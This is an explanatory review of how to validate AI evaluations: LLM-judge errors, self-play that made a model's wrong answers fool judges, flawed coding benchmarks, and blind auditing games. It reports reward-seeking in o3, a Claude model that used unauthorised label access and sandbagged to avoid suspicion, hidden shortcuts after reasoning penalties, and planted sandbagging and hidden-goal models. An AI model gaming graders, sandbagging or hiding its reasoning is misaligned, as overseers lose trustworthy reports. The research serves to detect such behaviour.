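Selection can produce a false gain even when the grader has no consistent bias. Chen and colleagues show this in the paper containing their census of self-improvement research. They consider a system that proposes changes to itself and keeps a change whenever the resulting score on a fixed set of tasks beats the best so far. They assume that no proposal makes a real difference and that each score contains an independent random error.

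Under these assumptions, each of the first *i* scores is equally likely to be the highest, so the *i*th score sets a new record with probability 1 ÷ *i*. With the original system and 99 proposals, there are 100 scores:

expected accepted changes = 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

The final score is the highest of 100 random draws. If the errors are normally distributed, it will average about 2.5 standard deviations above the true score. The team would see about four successive improvements from changes that did nothing, and with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the total gain would be about 5 points. The expected gain on new tasks scored by an unbiased grader would be zero.

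Besides testing on new tasks, Chen and colleagues suggest running the same loop with shuffled feedback to measure the gain that selection produces by itself. A team can also accept a change only when the gain is too large to be noise. Chen and colleagues cite experiments by Sun and colleagues in which a rule of this kind reduced the share of false acceptances from as much as 20.7% to zero.

Real systems often do better than this calculation suggests. Chen and colleagues cite studies of ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, and Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, where repeated use of the same test data caused less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts. One likely reason is that competing systems get many of the same questions right and wrong, so their scores share much of their random error.

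Suppose two versions of a model are each right on 80% of 1,000 questions. If their errors are independent, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. If their results differ on only 20 questions, the standard deviation is about 0.45 points, so there is much less noise to select from. If their errors are identical, a system with no real improvements would never accept a change.

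The ImageNet and Kaggle results are reassuring about reusing an answer key, but much less so about LLM judges, because a judge may make the same kind of mistake on new questions as on old ones.

### A model trained on its own verdicts

Zhou's main experiment tested *self-play*, here meaning that one model writes answers, judges them and learns from the verdicts. The model was Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, and the questions came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Each round had three steps:

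1. The model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions.
2. The same model judged the answers without seeing the correct ones.
3. Where the verdicts on a question differed, Zhou paired a passed answer with a failed one and trained the model to favour the first.

To measure real progress, Zhou checked whether the model's final answers to 1,319 separate test questions exactly matched the official answers. Neither the judge nor the training process had access to this check.

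Across three runs, the judge's average pass rate rose from 72% to 94% during training, while the model's true accuracy stayed at about 20%. The gap between pass rate and accuracy was already 51 points at the start, when 21% of answers were correct, and training widened it by about 23 points, to 74.

A validation before training would have been badly misleading afterwards. The original judge had a sensitivity of 96.4% and a specificity of 34.9%. With these figures, the sensitivity-specificity correction turns the initial pass rate of 71.6% into an accuracy of 21%, which is right. Applying the same correction after training gives:

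(0.938 + 0.349 − 1) ÷ (0.964 + 0.349 − 1) ≈ 92%

The true accuracy was 20%. The correction failed because the judge now passed about nine in ten wrong answers, compared with 65% before.

Because the same model wrote and judged the answers, training could have made the judge more lenient. Zhou tested this by having the untrained judge grade the trained model's answers to 128 of the questions. Its false-positive rate was 89%, up from 65% on the original answers, although the number of wrong answers had hardly changed, so the answers had become more convincing. The wrong answers that passed were neatly structured but contained arithmetic mistakes. They were shorter on average than before, so a preference for length doesn't explain the result.

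A control experiment used the same data and training method but rewarded exact matches with the official answers. Accuracy rose by 3 points, and the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy changed by less than 1 point. Training on the judge's verdicts raised the pass rate by 14 points without improving accuracy. This is strong evidence that the judge's verdicts, rather than the training method, caused the inflation.

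The control also fits the findings of Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), who survey 1,250 papers in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*. They conclude that training on a model's own output works where people or programs can check the answers, as in code and mathematics, but less well elsewhere.

### Why accuracy limits the gap

Zhou's formula for the gap follows from the pass-rate formula behind the sensitivity-specificity correction. The *false-negative rate* is the share of correct answers that the grader fails, or one minus its sensitivity. Subtracting accuracy from both sides of the pass-rate formula gives:

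gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × false-negative rate

In one of the three runs, the trained model answered about 20% of questions correctly, and the judge passed 90.6% of wrong answers and failed about 3.5% of right ones. The judge's pass rate therefore exceeded the model's true accuracy by 0.80 × 0.906 − 0.20 × 0.035, or about 72 points.

The gap between the pass rate and the share of correct answers can't exceed the share of wrong answers, because a pass rate can't exceed 100%. Zhou calls this bound falsifiable, but no experiment could violate it. The experiments do show how close training can bring a model to the limit. In the main experiment, the gap averaged 74 points out of a possible 79.

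Gaps were much smaller where models were more accurate. In the main experiment, Zhou deliberately lowered the model's accuracy by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and asking for only a final answer and a short explanation. With reasoning on, the model answered 84% of a related set of questions correctly before training, and the gap after training was 9 points. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, accuracy was 89% and the judge's score was slightly lower. A gap of 74 points is therefore a poor guide to the gap to expect when a strong model answers easy questions.

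However, a judge can be poor even when the gap is small. With reasoning on, the judge passed 54% of the wrong answers that remained after training. That hardly affects an average score when few answers are wrong, but it would matter to someone relying on the judge to catch mistakes. A more capable model can also have low accuracy if people use it for harder problems.

Training doesn't always expose the judge's weaknesses. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 12B as both writer and judge, accuracy stayed flat in all five runs. The pass rate rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86% in three of them and didn't rise in the other two.

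Zhou trained only open models with at most 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of 2026. Size made little difference within that range. After self-play, the gap was 64 points for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and 53 points for one with 14 billion. The best current judges make far fewer mistakes on mathematics, so they would probably start with a smaller gap, but the experiment can't show how well they would withstand training.

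### Other judges and ensembles

A team might try to catch these errors with a judge from another developer, or by requiring several judges to agree. Zhou tested both methods on the answers from one run. The last column shows each judge's rise divided by the rise for the judge used in training.

| Judge | Wrong answers passed before training | After training | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in training) | 65.1% | 90.6% | 1.00 |
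| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 0.77 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama all pass | 43.8% | 55.2% | 0.45 |

Training did not use the Gemma or Llama judge, but both passed the new mistakes more often. The three judges together still passed 55% of the wrong answers, and the average over all three runs was 65%.

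The ensemble helped little because two of its members passed more than 90% of the wrong answers. Even with independent errors, it would have passed about 47% of them (0.906 × 0.918 × 0.568). Shared errors raised that to 55%, only slightly below the 56.8% that Llama passed alone. The ensemble also failed many correct answers, so its Youden's *J* fell from 0.31 to 0.09.

Ensembles of judges can be more useful when their members are stricter. On the programming problems, before any training, three judges individually passed 60%, 45% and 26% of the wrong programs, while 16% passed all three. Requiring agreement let through fewer wrong programs than using the strictest judge alone, but if the judges' errors had been independent, only about 7% would have passed.

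Zhou also trained the model to satisfy all three judges at once. The share of wrong answers that passed all three rose from 41% to 73%, while true accuracy stayed the same. The model had learned to make mistakes that also fooled Qwen3-14B, a judge not used in that training, which went from passing 56% of wrong answers to 85%.

Zhou proves that voting can't solve this under certain conditions. Suppose each judge is more likely to pass an answer the more plausible it looks, and the judges' verdicts on wrong answers are otherwise independent. Suppose also that an extra vote to pass never counts against an answer, as in majority voting and unanimity. If training makes wrong answers look more plausible, the voting rule can't become better at rejecting them. The proof assumes that all the judges respond to the same quality, so it doesn't cover adding a program that runs the code, which responds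 to whether the code works.

An audit that shares a fraction λ of the original judge's bias reports that fraction of the false gain as real, according to Chen and colleagues' formula for shared errors. Any rise in the pass rate on wrong answers is a false gain, so the last column of the table gives a rough estimate of λ. The estimate is about 0.35 for Llama and 0.60 for Gemma, although Gemma's pass rate had less room to rise because it already passed 76% of wrong answers. λ is zero for the exact-match check.

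The false gain can build up over many changes. Chen and colleagues prove that if each accepted change adds at least δ to the judge's bias, and the audit's other errors average out, the audit will on average overstate the true gain by at least λ × δ × the expected number of accepted changes. With λ at 0.5, δ at 1 point and 20 expected accepted changes, the average overstatement is at least 10 points. Using new questions in the audit doesn't remove the overstatement if the second judge is biased on those questions too.

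### Making the judge answer first

Changing how the judge worked had a much larger effect than adding judges. Zhou first told the Qwen judge to solve each problem itself and reject the answer if uncertain. On 128 test questions, the judge still passed 71.9% of the trained model's wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's, and counted a pass only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the model's answer throughout.

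Under the second procedure, the judge passes a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself. If it works independently, its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate on those problems. The judge solved 93% of the problems on its own, so the limit was about 7%. The actual rate was lower, probably because there are many ways to get a mathematics problem wrong and two solvers rarely make the same mistake.

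The limit can also be used to test whether a judge is working independently. A false-positive rate of 72% is about ten times what an independent solver could produce, so the answer on display must have influenced the judge despite the instruction to solve the problem. This matches what Zheng and colleagues found with GPT-4 in 2023. But Zhou changed the order of the steps and the rule for passing an answer together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

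Hiding the model's answer until the judge had solved the problem worked equally well. On the full test set, the judge passed about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones, both before and after training. When Zhou used these verdicts as the training signal instead of the original ones, the judge passed none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. This change prevented false progress, but the model's accuracy again didn't improve much.

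This remedy depends on the judge being able to solve the problem. In the main experiment, turning off reasoning limited the model to about 20% accuracy when it wrote answers, while the judge could solve 93% of the same problems. Evaluators can't count on such an advantage when they grade the strongest models.

In the programming experiment, making the 1.7-billion-parameter judge write its own solution first widened the gap for its favourite of 16 programs from 59 to 64 points, because most of its own solutions were wrong. For the 8-billion-parameter judge, the gap fell from 38 to 23 points. The method also requires answers that a judge can easily compare. Two good essays on the same question may have little in common, so writing one first wouldn't give the judge a simple test for the other.

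### Models that take the grader into account

Zhou's results could arise without the model knowing anything about the judge, because training favoured answers that passed. A more capable model might form beliefs about what its grader rewards and act on them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this *reward-seeking* and measure how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change.

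The researchers studied saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks. This training run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. The researchers trained two versions of each copy on invented documents that made opposite claims. In one experiment, the first set of documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the second set reversed the two preferences.

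Both versions then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. At a late stage of training, the version that believed the grader rewarded finishing broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the version that believed the grader rewarded honesty. At an earlier stage, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of the belief therefore grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

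The late-stage model already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it was trained on any documents. Training it to believe that the grader rewarded finishing changed little, so it may already have been acting on something like that belief. Its honesty in the other condition seems to have depended largely on the belief that the grader would reward honesty.

Højmark and colleagues used invented documents because a capable model might recognise an instruction in the prompt as a test. Across 14 coding evaluations, they gave models conflicting claims about which coding style different parties preferred. As training continued, the models increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference over that of users or developers. To check whether later versions were simply more influenced by documents of any kind, they also tested conflicts between two parties other than the grader. Those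 results changed comparatively little, which suggests that the trend was specific to graders.

The size of the trend varied between evaluations, and o3 is an older model that OpenAI trained further before release. Reinforcement learning may also have different effects at other companies. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports that most safety-relevant properties of Gemini models came from the earlier stages of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text and then from example responses. The researchers caution against generalising to other model families. *Why Do Models Task Game* is closer to the o3 results. It finds that DeepSeek v4 Pro's beliefs about oversight and the grader's ability affect whether it games a task.

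Reward-seeking makes validation harder even if the grader is accurate on every output it grades. A model may behave well when it expects a grader to reward good behaviour and differently when it expects no grading. A random sample of graded outputs then reveals little about how the model behaves the rest of the time.

Evaluators can look for signs of this in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Højmark and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic's documentation in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct labels for a task. Its reasoning, unlike its answer, showed that it had deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

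Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning can destroy this evidence. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggested shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

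If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then every 100 at the start became 126 at the end, and unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 46. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour became more common. Google's evidence comes from one small run that wasn't part of any production model. But in a comparable run where the penalty couldn't depend on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

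Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning, but avoiding such penalties may not be enough to keep the reasoning informative. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes training open models on tasks whose graders they could cheat. When the researchers added a common penalty that keeps a model's outputs close to the original model's, the trained model learned to cheat while its reasoning described genuinely solving the problem.

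## Do test suites and benchmarks agree with expert review?

The people who write a test suite can leave out things that matter or require things that nobody asked for. Tests still look more objective than LLM judges because they run a program instead of reading it, so polished writing can't influence the result.

Suppose a developer asks for a function that reports whether a year is a leap year, and tests it on 2023, 2024 and 2026. A program that only checks whether the year is divisible by four will pass, although it is wrong about 2100. Tests that are too *weak*, like these, raise the false-positive rate. Now suppose the tests call the function `is_leap_year`, a name the developer never specified. A correct program that uses the name `leap_year` will fail because the tests are too *narrow*, which lowers the sensitivity.

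A benchmark can also measure performance on its own tasks accurately and still be a poor guide to the work people take it to represent. *Criterion validity* is how well a score agrees with an outcome that matters. For example, a driving test has criterion validity if people who do well on it have fewer accidents. Epoch AI, a research group, points out that SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 bug fixes from twelve popular Python projects, and that most of the bugs are simple. A model's high score could be accurate for those tasks even if the model is bad at designing new software or working on a company's private code.

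### Tests that fail correct code

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 after engineers screened 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark, with three experts reviewing each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) audits the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported.

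The engineers found serious flaws in 82 of these tasks (59.4%). In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow. For example, one task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so many correct solutions fail immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description. One of these tasks came from a code change that fixed three bugs. Its description covers only one of them, but its tests check all three.

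Those 82 tasks are 16% of the benchmark. If none of them could be solved fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, roughly three points above the best reported score of 80.9%. The audit is much less informative about weak tests, because it covered only tasks that o3 often failed. Weak tests make a task easier to pass, so they are more likely to be among the 362 tasks the audit left out.

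The tasks and their solutions are also public, so models may have seen them in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required an `edit_only` parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the project had added this parameter around that time. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks.

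OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark because it concluded that they increasingly reflected models' exposure to the tasks during training. It didn't measure how much this exposure raised scores. But 31 tasks make up about 6% of the benchmark, and the best score had risen by only 6 points in the previous six months.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 as suspicious, and five engineers reviewed each one. They judged 249 tasks to be broken, or 34.1% of the public set. In a separate review, AI agents and a researcher judged 27.4% to be broken. The engineers considered weak tests the main problem in 9.4% of the 731 tasks.

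Models had reached a pass rate of 80.3% on this benchmark. If the engineers were right, only 66% of the tasks were sound, so at least 14 points of that score came from broken tasks. Weak tests could account for about 9 of those points. The other 5 or more must come from tasks with other flaws, which a model could pass by guessing what the tests required or having seen the solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

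*SWE-bench Pro is even worse* reports a separate audit of every task, which found that 15% to 24% were unsolvable because of ambiguity or narrow tests. This is fairly close to the results of OpenAI's two reviews, which put the share of broken tasks at 23% and 25%, excluding those with weak tests.

### Code that passes but would not be merged

The nonprofit evaluator METR has studied the opposite problem by having people review code that passed its tests. The *maintainers* of an open-source project decide whether to *merge* a proposed change into the software. Their decision reflects what users of AI-written code care about more closely than a test result does.

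METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a small early study of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model now several generations old. The model attempted 18 tasks from two large projects, and its code passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers reviewed 15 submissions and judged that none could be merged without further work. But only four of the 15 had passed the tests, too few to estimate how often passing code is fit to merge.

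Reviewers rejected all four passing submissions for lacking adequate tests of their own. Three also had poor documentation, but only one failed to do its main job. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing submission, about a third of the time the original tasks had taken.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is a later, larger study. Four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written patches (code changes) for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, so these results are also dated. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each patch, though they could sometimes have guessed from the style.

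The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68%. METR treated this as a measure of the reviewers' inconsistency and divided the AI merge rates by 0.68. On average, the merge rate was 34.9 percentage points below the test pass rate before the adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterwards, so inconsistency accounted for about 11 points of the original gap.

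The two gaps imply that the tests passed about 58% of the AI patches and the maintainers would have merged about 23%:

adjusted merge rate = 23% ÷ 0.68 ≈ 33%

This is the sensitivity-specificity correction from earlier, with a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 100%. It assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones. Under that assumption, about 58% of the patches that passed the tests were good enough to merge. If maintainers accept one in ten bad patches, the figure falls to about 51%.

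The 68% acceptance rate comes from only 47 human fixes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, and the gap anywhere from 16 to 29 points. METR's published error margins don't include this uncertainty. Still, the gap would disappear only if maintainers accepted about 39% of human fixes, which is far below that range.

A second measure suggests that the gap reflects more than fussiness about details. The maintainers rated how close each patch was to being mergeable, and about 85% of the human fixes scored 80% or higher. When METR counted every AI patch above that mark as a success, the models still scored only about half as high as they had on the tests.

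The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each in the study, so some of this variation may reflect how strict those two people were. The average of 24 points is not a reliable estimate for other projects.

METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. It checked this on 27 tasks and found only one where the tests had failed a valid patch. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but METR didn't choose those tasks at random, and one in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%. OpenAI's engineers also asked a different question, whether the tests could fail a correct solution. A task can have such tests even when the patches that models write for it are wrong.

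METR's study shows that a test score of 60% is a poor estimate of how much of an agent's work a project could accept without changes. The models may still have been capable of writing mergeable code, because they had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review.

Merge rates from real projects are an imperfect measure of code quality too. Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, find that whether an agent's patch is merged also depends on how well the agent responds to reviewers and fits in with the project's working practices. METR avoided much of this problem by asking maintainers to judge finished patches.

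### Research that its experts rejected

Tests work best when someone can specify a correct result in advance, which is hard for original research. PaperBench can grade a replication because the original paper already exists. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) instead tested agents on the main questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the AI conference NeurIPS. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model usage for each question, plus computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would any conference submission.

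They rejected both, giving one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, and objected to poorly chosen data, conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence, and writing that was hard to understand. The agents had surveyed the literature, run hundreds of experiments and fixed technical faults without human help, so they would have scored highly on a benchmark of those steps.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Either fact could have made them harsher. But AI reviewers that saw the papers raised many of the same objections, so bias is unlikely to explain both rejections. Two papers are far too few to estimate how often agents succeed. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures, but newer models have since replaced both models they tested.

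The AI reviewers were generally more lenient than the authors. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, but its usual verdict was a "weak reject", and one outside tool recommended accepting early drafts. Both papers deserved rejection, so a program that rejected every paper would have appeared more accurate than any of these reviewers. The experiment therefore provides some evidence about the AI reviewers' specificity but none about their sensitivity.

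Favourable AI reviews are even harder to interpret without human verdicts. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), AI reviewers gave papers by autonomous agents favourable or borderline ratings for a workshop, but nobody had calibrated those reviewers against human decisions.

Ordinary peer review is a weak standard to calibrate against. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second run. These figures imply that each committee accepted about 25% of papers. At that rate they would have agreed on 62.5% by chance, so kappa is about 0.33. Authors who have spent months on a question can probably judge an answer to it more reliably, but each can review very few papers.

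### Graders published with an agreement figure

Some benchmarks come with a measurement of how well their grader agrees with experts. The fair baseline for that measurement is how well the experts agree with each other.

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice, uses GPT-4.1 to check whether responses meet criteria written by physicians. Its validation set has 29,511 items, each with verdicts from about two physicians. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the validation on 3,000 of these items and got almost the same result as OpenAI. *MeditronFO* (2026) tested a newer grader, Gemma 4 31B, on the full set and measured how well the physicians agreed with each other. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, includes a check on 52 of the English cases.

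In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had experts from 44 occupations choose between unlabeled work by models and by people, and also built an automated grader from GPT-5. *MKA* (2026) uses the same agreement measure for professional tasks with detailed pass-or-fail criteria.

| Grader | Measure | Agreement with experts | Agreement among experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, GPT-4.1 | Macro-F1 | 0.709 | 0.672 |
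| HealthBench, Gemma 4 31B | Macro-F1 | 0.698 | 0.672 |
| HealthBench, 52 cases | Macro-F1 | 0.667 to 0.674 | 0.728 |
| GDPval, GPT-5 | Average agreement | 65.7% | 70.8% |
| *MKA* | Average agreement | 96.2% | 99.8% |

*Macro-F1* is the average of two scores, one for the verdict "met" and one for "not met", with equal weight given to each. The score for a verdict is twice the number of items on which both raters gave it, divided by the total number of times the two raters gave it. A perfect Macro-F1 is 1, and the example grader in the first section would score 0.88.

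On the full HealthBench set, both graders agreed with physicians slightly more than physicians agreed with each other, so either could probably stand in for a single physician on these criteria. On the 52 cases, physicians agreed with each other more than with the graders, so the claim that graders match physicians depends partly on the sample. Physicians also disagreed on the non-English *JHealthBench-L*, where two of them agreed on 75.6% of 911 items (kappa = 0.51).

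The gap between GDPval's two agreement figures is larger than it looks, because a grader that chose at random between the model's work and the human's would agree with experts 50% of the time. If each comparison has a right answer and errors are independent, the earlier formula for agreement gives a rough estimate of accuracy. Experts who agree with each other 70.8% of the time would each be right about 82% of the time, and a grader that agrees with them 65.7% of the time would be right about 74% of the time. A gap of 5 points in agreement therefore becomes 8 points in accuracy. Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider the grader a full substitute for experts, and they excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because it couldn't grade them reliably.

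The experts in *MKA* agreed on 99.8% of verdicts because its criteria are objective checks, such as whether a calculated value falls within a set range. Most of the grader's disagreements with them are therefore probably grader errors. But high agreement shows only that the criteria are easy to apply. Showing that work that meets them would satisfy a client requires separate evidence of criterion validity.

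Agreement is lower when experts write their own marking schemes. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), automated scores were within 10 percentage points of human scores in 40% of cases, while pairs of human graders were that close in 46.7%. The rank correlation between automated and human scores was 0.54. The paper claims only that the two tend to move in the same direction, which is reasonable given these numbers.

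### Whether errors cancel in comparisons

Developers mostly use benchmarks to compare models, and errors that affect every model equally don't change the ranking. Suppose 16% of tasks are impossible, and two models can solve 90% and 80% of the rest. They will score about 76% and 67%. Both scores are too low and the lead shrinks from 10 points to about 8, but the better model still ranks first. If a grader adds the same 5 points to every score, the lead doesn't change at all. METR accepts this defence of using benchmarks to compare models.

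The ranking can reverse if the weaker model has an advantage on the flawed tasks. If it has seen their solutions in training and passes all of them, its score rises from 67% to 83%, and it overtakes the better model. This matters most when comparing strong models that solve nearly all the fair tasks, because the flawed tasks then account for most of the remaining difference in scores.

Errors also don't cancel out when the grader is more lenient towards some models than others, as Mistral Large seemed to be towards Qwen on the biology questions. METR estimated the task length, in human working time, at which each model succeeds half the time. The estimates were 31 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 35 for Claude Opus 4 and 39 for GPT-5 when success meant passing the tests. They were 6, 4 and 2 minutes, the opposite order, when success meant the maintainers' approval. METR warns that these estimates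 are unstable, and the differences are small enough to be noise. But it also found that GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than the Anthropic models', a weakness that the tests wouldn't detect.

GDPval's grader agreed less well with experts on the work of strong OpenAI models, so its errors may bias comparisons between those models and others. The experts' own judgments can also be less reliable for some models than for others. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), two groups of physicians applied criteria to the same Chinese medical answers. Their agreement was poor in about 6% of cases for the three models on which they agreed most, and in 29% for Claude Opus 4.6.

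Comparing scores from different graders is even riskier. *MeditronFO* used Gemma 4 31B to grade gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and compared the scores with those OpenAI had published using GPT-4.1 as the grader. Gemma's scores were 6.9 points higher on the full HealthBench and 11.6 points higher on its hard subset, but 6.4 points lower on the criteria that physicians had agreed on. Some of the difference may come from how each team ran the model. But no single adjustment would make the two graders' scores comparable, even though both graders agree with physicians about equally well.

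Cancellation doesn't help when a decision depends on the score itself. SWE-bench Verified was part of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company uses to track dangerous capabilities. For that purpose, narrow tests are a bigger concern than weak ones because they can make a model look less capable than it is. Weak tests are the bigger concern for someone deciding whether to merge an agent's code without reading it.

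## How can a method for finding hidden behaviour be validated?

*Alignment auditing* means searching a model for hidden or unintended behaviour, such as a secret objective or deliberately poor performance on a test. Nobody has a list of the goals that a language model conceals, so when an audit finds nothing, auditors can't tell whether the model is harmless or the method missed something.

To validate a method for finding hidden behaviour, researchers train a known behaviour into a model, give the model to auditors who don't know what the behaviour is, and count how often the auditors find it. They call such a model a *model organism*, after the animals that biologists study as stand-ins for people. If they also include models without the planted behaviour, they can count false alarms.

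### Blind auditing games

Anthropic organised a game of this kind in 2025. Its researchers trained a model to give answers that reward models would score highly, and to conceal that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) reports that three of four blinded teams worked out the objective. The teams had to name the objective, so a lucky guess was unlikely. But three successes in four are compatible with a true success rate from 30% to 95%, and all four teams examined the same model.

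That game had no harmless models designed to draw false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) added some. Sandbagging means hiding one's true abilities during an evaluation. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a secret trigger. The other three were harmless, but two of them had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion. A blue team had 160 person-hours to examine the models without retraining them, then another 80 in which it could retrain them. The table gives the blue team's estimate of the probability that each model was a sandbagger.

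| Model | What it really was | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless copy of a small model, with extra layers | 95% | 95% |

Before retraining, the team judged only one of the five models correctly. It flagged all three harmless models and recommended Cedar as the only one fit to deploy. Retraining led the team to correctly flag Cedar and clear Maple, but it also reversed its correct verdict on Oak, so it ended with two right out of five.

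Yew is the most instructive mistake. The team had a small model that it knew to be harmless, for comparison. Yew was that same model with extra layers that did nothing, so it looked like a large model performing suspiciously badly. (The rules barred the team from working out which original model each one came from.)

Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its stated probabilities, and five models are too few to estimate error rates. The most useful finding was that training on a single correct example of a task brought both sandbagging models up to full performance on that task, though the team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking tasks. The training sometimes improved harmless models too, so it worked better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it.

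Outside a game, hidden goals may be rare, which makes false alarms matter even more. Suppose a method flags 60% of models that have a hidden goal and 10% of those that don't, and 20 of every 1,000 models have one. It will flag 12 of the 20 models with a hidden goal and 98 of the 980 without one, so 89% of its alarms will be false.

### Larger sets of planted models

People can't audit a model again once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, which can start afresh each time. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, such as subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They trained each behaviour in two ways, on example conversations and on documents describing it, and combined each way with two methods of training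 the model not to confess, which made 56 models.

The investigator examined every model 16 times with each set of tools. With ordinary chat alone, it found the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Behaviour found |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of a reply, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
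| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools helped only when another model generated many varied prompts for them. When the investigator had to write the prompts itself, none of the three beat ordinary chat. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the investigator never used it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a *tool-to-agent gap*, meaning that a tool can produce the right evidence without the investigator reaching the right conclusion.

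Honesty steering adds a fixed adjustment to a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The steered models often falsely confessed to misbehaviour, and the investigator wasted time on these confessions.

*White-box* tools, which read or alter a model's activations, helped most with models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, where success rose from 40.2% with chat alone to an average of 46.9%. With the stronger training, white-box tools lowered success by about 4 points. How the behaviour was planted mattered at least as much as most of the tools. Averaged over all the tools, success was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest.

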